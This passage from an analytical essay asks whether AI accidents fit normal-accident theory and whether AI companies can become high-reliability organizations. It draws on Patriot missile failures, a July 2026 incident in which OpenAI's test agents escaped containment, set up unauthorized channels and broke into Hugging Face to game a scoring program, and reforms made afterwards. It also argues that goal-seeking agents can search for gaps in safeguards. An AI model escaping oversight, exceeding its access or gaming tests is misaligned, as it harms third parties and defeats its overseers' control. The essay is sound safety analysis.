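- About a week after that, a battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Patriot radars that stood close together and followed the same aircraft could produce a false track of an incoming missile.

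The Tornado and F-16 cases also fail the test, since people had seen both hazards beforehand. Tight coupling left the Tornado little chance once the system had misidentified it, but unfolding quickly does not make a known hazard a normal accident. The F/A-18 case is a much better candidate. Each radar was working properly, and the false track came from their interaction. Ding accepts that this interaction would have been hard to discover during development.

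Ding's own explanation is that Raytheon followed a "waterfall" model, in which developers fix the requirements first and then design, build and test the software in sequence. Soldiers tried the system only near the end, when changing the basic design was too expensive. He finds a similar pattern in two naval disasters. He contrasts these cases with the planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, which an Air Force team had built with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the team fixed it within twelve hours. Ding concedes that this was only one mission.

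Ding's theory and Perrow's can both be true, because poor development may be why a military ends up with a complex, tightly coupled system. But it weakens the Patriot case as evidence for Maas's argument, since only one of the four events looks like a normal accident. The case is also weak evidence about opaque models, because the faults Ding describes were in conventional software and how it was used.

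### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had directed them to do this.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's term without checking whether the systems involved were complex or tightly coupled. It also says Perrow never considered accepting normal accidents when redesign would cost more, but he would have kept chemical plants for roughly that reason. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, instead blames basic lapses in monitoring and engineering.

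The incident was arguably complex, since weaknesses at two companies combined and agents with separate tasks influenced each other. The people in charge did not foresee the result, but some of their colleagues had seen part of it. OpenAI reports that in late May an internal team noticed agents communicating and using the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Whether the incident counts as complex therefore depends on whose foresight is considered, as with Three Mile Island and the Davis-Besse memo that preceded it.

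The case for tight coupling is weak. About six weeks passed between the first observation and the break-in. The intrusion was at its worst from July 11 to 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and began to stop the tests that day. The people who could have stepped in had time to do so but did not know they needed to. Williams and Yampolskiy's separate scores for delay and observability describe this better than Perrow's chart.

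The incident also does not fit Perrow's later description of a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe. OpenAI ran the agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure the agents' capabilities, and it concedes that it could have responded faster to some early signals. Haldar's reading seems closer to the evidence than the Foundation's, although better monitoring would not have made the agents' behavior easier to predict.

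Some of this remains unclear from the public record. OpenAI is still reviewing why its staff did not connect the early signs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, so their investigation cannot establish what went wrong in May and June.

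### Parts that pursue goals

The components in the accidents Perrow describes have no aims, so their failures have to line up by chance. The valve at Three Mile Island, for example, did not stick open in order to get past a safeguard. Williams and Yampolskiy use the common image of safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens when the holes in every slice align. A capable AI agent can look for those holes, so an accident need not depend on chance.

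Suppose that one in every 1,000 possible sequences of actions gets through all the safeguards. A single random disturbance then has a 0.1 percent chance of getting through. An agent that tries 5,000 sequences at random has a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.999^5,000), and one that learns from its failures would probably need fewer attempts. An agent could cause in a week an accident that might take centuries to happen by chance.

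Sienicki and Sienicki explain that a system that is not hostile may still choose actions, such as gaining access to more resources, simply because they improve its chances of completing a task. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. The company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident.

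Goals can also make failures easier to foresee, because designers can ask what a system with a given goal would try, as security engineers do with human attackers. Williams and Yampolskiy recommended in 2021 that developers treat some goal-seeking AI as a weak human adversary and disconnect more capable systems from outside networks. But an agent can act on a false belief about how to reach its goal. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how to satisfy the test's scoring program, but they had misunderstood how OpenAI's version worked, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

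### Finding interactions in advance

If a normal accident is one that nobody anticipated, better anticipation should make them rarer. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson helped develop, is a method for finding interactions that can be dangerous even when no part has failed. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller gets. For every command on the diagram, they ask what would happen if it never came, was harmful, came at the wrong time, or lasted too long or not long enough. Finally, they work out how each of these could happen.

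Mylius applied the method to the research agent described above, with the theft of company secrets as the loss to prevent. The dangers he found include a team shutting the agent down too late and an auditor approving malicious work. He also lists an agent setting up unauthorized communication channels as a hazard. He published the analysis in September 2025, ten months before OpenAI's agents set up such channels on a large scale.

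So at least one general kind of failure in the July incident was foreseeable, even if the particular route was not. There is also some evidence that STPA is practical. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But that is Google's estimate in hindsight, and the study did not involve a system that might try to get around the engineers' controls. STPA starts from a diagram of the connections analysts know about, and a capable agent may find one the diagram omits.

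## Can AI companies become high reliability organizations?

Analysts who look for dangerous interactions in advance will miss some, which means safety depends heavily on how quickly an organization notices trouble and how well it responds. High reliability organizations (HROs) seem to do both well. Dietterich argued in 2018 that in high-risk uses of AI, people and machines together must function as an HRO. He wanted AI systems to share the five HRO habits, for example by watching their own behavior for near misses. He also proposed that an AI system should monitor the human team for overconfidence and have the power to halt operations.

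Dietterich also advised against using AI where the people around it cannot be reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition 15 times at public events. They caught 234 people with outstanding warrants but also got 2,451 false alarms, about 91 percent of the total. Dietterich thought a police force could cope with this if staff checked every alarm. An officer with the same software in a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, has no time to check, which makes the situation tightly coupled in Perrow's terms.

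Dietterich was writing about organizations that use AI. A police force can get to know the faults of one product, while a company that develops AI keeps replacing its models with new ones whose failures nobody has seen yet. But AI companies also use their own models heavily, and they run agents internally long before release, as OpenAI was doing when the July 2026 incident happened.

### Calls to learn from nuclear power

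David Robinson, who left OpenAI in autumn 2026 after three and a half years, wrote in *The Atlantic* that the leading AI companies should operate like aviation or nuclear power, with redundant safeguards and careful planning, so that an ordinary human error cannot lead to disaster (Japan Today, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*). At OpenAI he had overseen the safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of the company's rules on dangerous capabilities. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that this approach no longer works as AI grows more capable. OpenAI replied that it is tightening security in its research systems, monitoring its models better and working more with outside testers (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

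Three weeks later, Akhil Bhardwaj wrote in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies are "hostages of one another", since one reckless company can push the rest to follow. He thinks the nuclear industry had a similar problem and managed to regulate itself. Kroll and colleagues agree that nuclear power changed once companies saw that their survival depended on safety, but they describe this recognition as "at best, uneven" in the technology industry.

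Following the nuclear example may also require more than extra safeguards. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, says that mature industries do not begin an operation if they cannot assure its safety to the required level. An AI company that followed this rule strictly might have to cancel some training runs.

### Different work and slower feedback

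Raymond Arnold spent about ten hours on the HRO literature and doubted that much of it would transfer to AI companies (*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, 2022). People on aircraft carriers, in power plants and in hospitals repeat roughly the same tasks, and a mistake usually leads to an accident quickly, whereas AI researchers try new things, and a flaw in a model may not show until much later. Arnold also saw a problem with deference to expertise, because the people who are best at designing AI may not be good at imagining how it could go wrong.

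Arnold found some evidence from hospitals that organizations can acquire the habits on purpose. One report described a program in which serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. He found the zero hard to believe, partly because the program counted departures from a vague "standard of care". He later used nine years, more than twice as long as ChatGPT has existed, as a rough lower bound on how long such a change of culture takes.

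Since 2022, part of the work at AI companies has become more like work on an aircraft carrier. Staff supervise long training runs and teams of agents, and have to decide when to stop them. OpenAI's failure to connect the early warnings before the July incident was the kind of lapse in this work that HRO habits are meant to prevent. Those habits are less useful to a researcher designing a new model. Arnold suspected that the design of new aircraft, which mostly work, would be a better parallel for model design, but he did not know where to find research on it.

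### What high-reliability engineering requires

Steven Byrnes describes that kind of design work in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Before he became an AI safety researcher, he worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built devices that had to work the first time, such as a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He wrote the piece in reply to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called rejecting the safety practices of other fields a very dumb mistake and had urged AI researchers to write a detailed specification.

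Byrnes says that engineers in such projects know exactly what the device should do, and in what conditions. They also have a model of how it works, from the tolerances of the parts to the performance of the whole, which predicts that the device will succeed. Then they test it, first in the laboratory and finally at full scale in realistic conditions. The tests have to produce many measurements to compare with the model's predictions, not just a pass, because a mismatch may reveal something the engineers overlooked.

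Nobody has any of this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Byrnes means AI that could, for example, found and run a company like Amazon. In 1994, Jeff Bezos could not have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist. An AGI would be valuable because it could come up with such new ideas, which is also why nobody could specify its work in advance. Byrnes still thinks developers badly need high-reliability engineering, since an AGI with a chance to take power permanently has to behave well the first time, but he admits he doesn't know how they could do it.

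One commenter, who mostly agreed with Byrnes about AGI, pointed out that written specifications already help considerably to keep current models safe. Companies write long documents on how a model should respond to, say, a medical question or a request for a bioweapon, and the documents grow as the models improve. But no engineering model predicts how reliably an AI system will follow such a document. Byrnes also thinks making the document longer does not help, because an AGI that obeys only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, and one that obeys the spirit would need only the rule "Don't do bad things."

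Another commenter wanted to start with narrow goals, such as a model that resists a certain kind of attack 99.99 percent of the time. Byrnes compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track. The car may be 99.99 percent reliable there and still fail at high speed in cold rain. When conditions change between testing and use, engineers can predict what will happen only if they understand the system deeply. He expects conditions to change greatly for AGI, because nobody can safely test how it would behave with a real chance to take over.

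A third reply was that engineers know how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. If 99.9 percent of the AIs in a data center pursue the goals their developers intended, the developers could use redundancy to handle the rest. Like other backups, redundant AIs work much less well if they share a weakness, as copies of one model may. A change in conditions can be a common cause of failure because it affects every copy at once, so Byrnes's answer about the car seems to apply here too.

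Byrnes's objection concerns engineering, so a company can still adopt the organizational habits. Staff can report near misses and halt a suspicious training run without an exact specification. But the Berkeley researchers found these habits in organizations that understood their technology almost completely, and AI companies lack that understanding. The habits may help an AI company catch familiar failures early but protect it much less against a model that behaves well in every test and badly afterward.

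### How standards slip

Organizations can also lose good habits without noticing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term *normalization of deviance* for the way departures from a safety norm come to seem acceptable because nothing has yet gone wrong. Before the loss of *Challenger*, engineers had repeatedly found erosion in the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets, and each safe return made it seem more acceptable. By the night before the launch, the engineers who objected had to prove that flying was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

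Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to the same process, through four mechanisms:

- Production pressure: competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, so the people who want to delay a release have to prove their case.
- False assurance from past success: a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, and staff take this as evidence that both the model and the tests are good.
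- Structural secrecy: the division of labor keeps information from the people who could act on it, even if nobody is hiding anything.
- Weakened outside oversight: AI companies define and conduct their own safety evaluations, much as Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, which crashed twice in 2018 and 2019.

The missed warnings at OpenAI look like structural secrecy. Kroll and colleagues give a banking example of production pressure. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test showing that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses tied to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

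Barkett and colleagues argue by analogy from three disasters (*Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX), which they chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They did not measure anything inside AI companies. They chose only failures, just as the Berkeley group chose only successes, so neither has a comparison group. Many organizations under commercial pressure may have all four mechanisms and never suffer a disaster.

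They also concede that the public evidence, such as safety researchers leaving and companies revising their safety policies, would look much the same if the companies were learning. To tell the difference, they suggest checking whether companies revise their policies after new safety findings or after moves by competitors. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came after safety incidents, which suggests learning, but a few months is too short for this test.

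To counter production pressure, they recommend that a company widen access to a model only when it has positive evidence that the model is safe, and that the person who can halt a release not report to the people who want to ship it.

### Why a safety culture cannot be installed

Kroll and colleagues warn against treating "become a high reliability organization" as a project with a checklist. They borrow a complaint from the scholar Susan Silbey that engineers think of culture as something like an operating system they can install. A culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether this prevents an accident depends on whether the organization has agreed beforehand to accept the consequences, as the Navy does when a sailor on the flight deck stops a landing.

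Official critics have a similar problem. In experiments, assigning someone to play devil's advocate had limited effects when the others knew the dissent was insincere. Kroll and colleagues say that a critic also needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group has information and a formal role in recommending safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions.

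Their most encouraging example comes from the technology industry. Site reliability engineers, who keep large internet services running, use an "error budget". A service that aims to work 99.9 percent of the time, for example, can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up that allowance, the company delays new features. Executives can often override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. The method works because leaders commit to it before they know which launch it will delay.

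AI companies could make similar commitments about, say, unexplained behavior in tests. But downtime costs a company money at once, and a little of it each month is acceptable, whereas no monthly number of catastrophes would be. Kroll and colleagues accept that when safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

### What AI companies did in 2026

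The July incident led OpenAI to change many of its practices. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, 2026, describes most of the changes. The table compares these and a few other measures with the habits of HROs and the conditions in which HROs operate.

| Habit or condition | What companies did in 2026 | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and started an internal reporting process | A single decision and a stated policy |
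| Reluctance to simplify | OpenAI has its strongest models continually test its containment | Possibly a habit, by the company's own account |
| Sensitivity to operations | OpenAI built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order | A stated policy with a technical system behind it |
| Readiness to halt work | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 | A single decision, though not the first |
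| Safety as a shared goal | OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model | A single decision |
| Well-understood technology | OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases | A stated policy, still unfinished |
| Scrutiny from outside | Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access | A stated policy already in use, but too new to call a habit |

The September pause was OpenAI's second in two months. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first on August 18. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed that slowdown to the July incident and to early signs that an upcoming model might reach the company's highest risk level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused again after a research model gained limited internet access. An HRO would stop expensive work after a near miss, as OpenAI did. But the second pause shows that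 the August measures had not fixed the containment problem. A junior engineer stopping a run on their own authority, and being thanked for it, would be better evidence of a habit than a pause of the whole program.

The halt system would probably have made little difference in July, because OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only after the worst of the intrusion was over. A more relevant new measure is that frontier training now runs without live internet access and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

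*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) described the new reporting process on September 16. Using it could become the most important habit of all, but it will help only if staff use it for small problems and managers make changes in response. A rise in reports would be encouraging at first, since it would probably mean that people were reporting more of what they saw.

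A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, proposes requiring safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behavior emerges as models become more capable. This is close to Byrnes's objection. A company can write a careful document without the understanding needed to make its argument strong.

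OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence here that an AI company can put safety ahead of a deadline. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, and that its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. This is evidence against the strongest version of the argument from production pressure. But it is only one decision, and outsiders cannot tell how often companies have released models despite worrying results.

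The embedded evaluators could eventually provide that kind of information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organizations. These organizations publish independently, but they set the scope of the work jointly with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

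METR's first months at Anthropic show both the value and the limits of independent assessment. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It separately said that an earlier Anthropic risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster, so readers could not fully check METR's conclusions.

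Such arrangements are also voluntary, whereas under Rochlin's definition, society lets an HRO operate only while it stays reliable. California and the European Union do impose some requirements, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company's practices meet them. At the White House in late September, AI executives promised internal controls and outside analysts as an alternative to government rules. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that this accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators whose access and funding do not depend on the companies. The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI give evaluators access and a limited right to publish, while the NRC can order a reactor to shut down.
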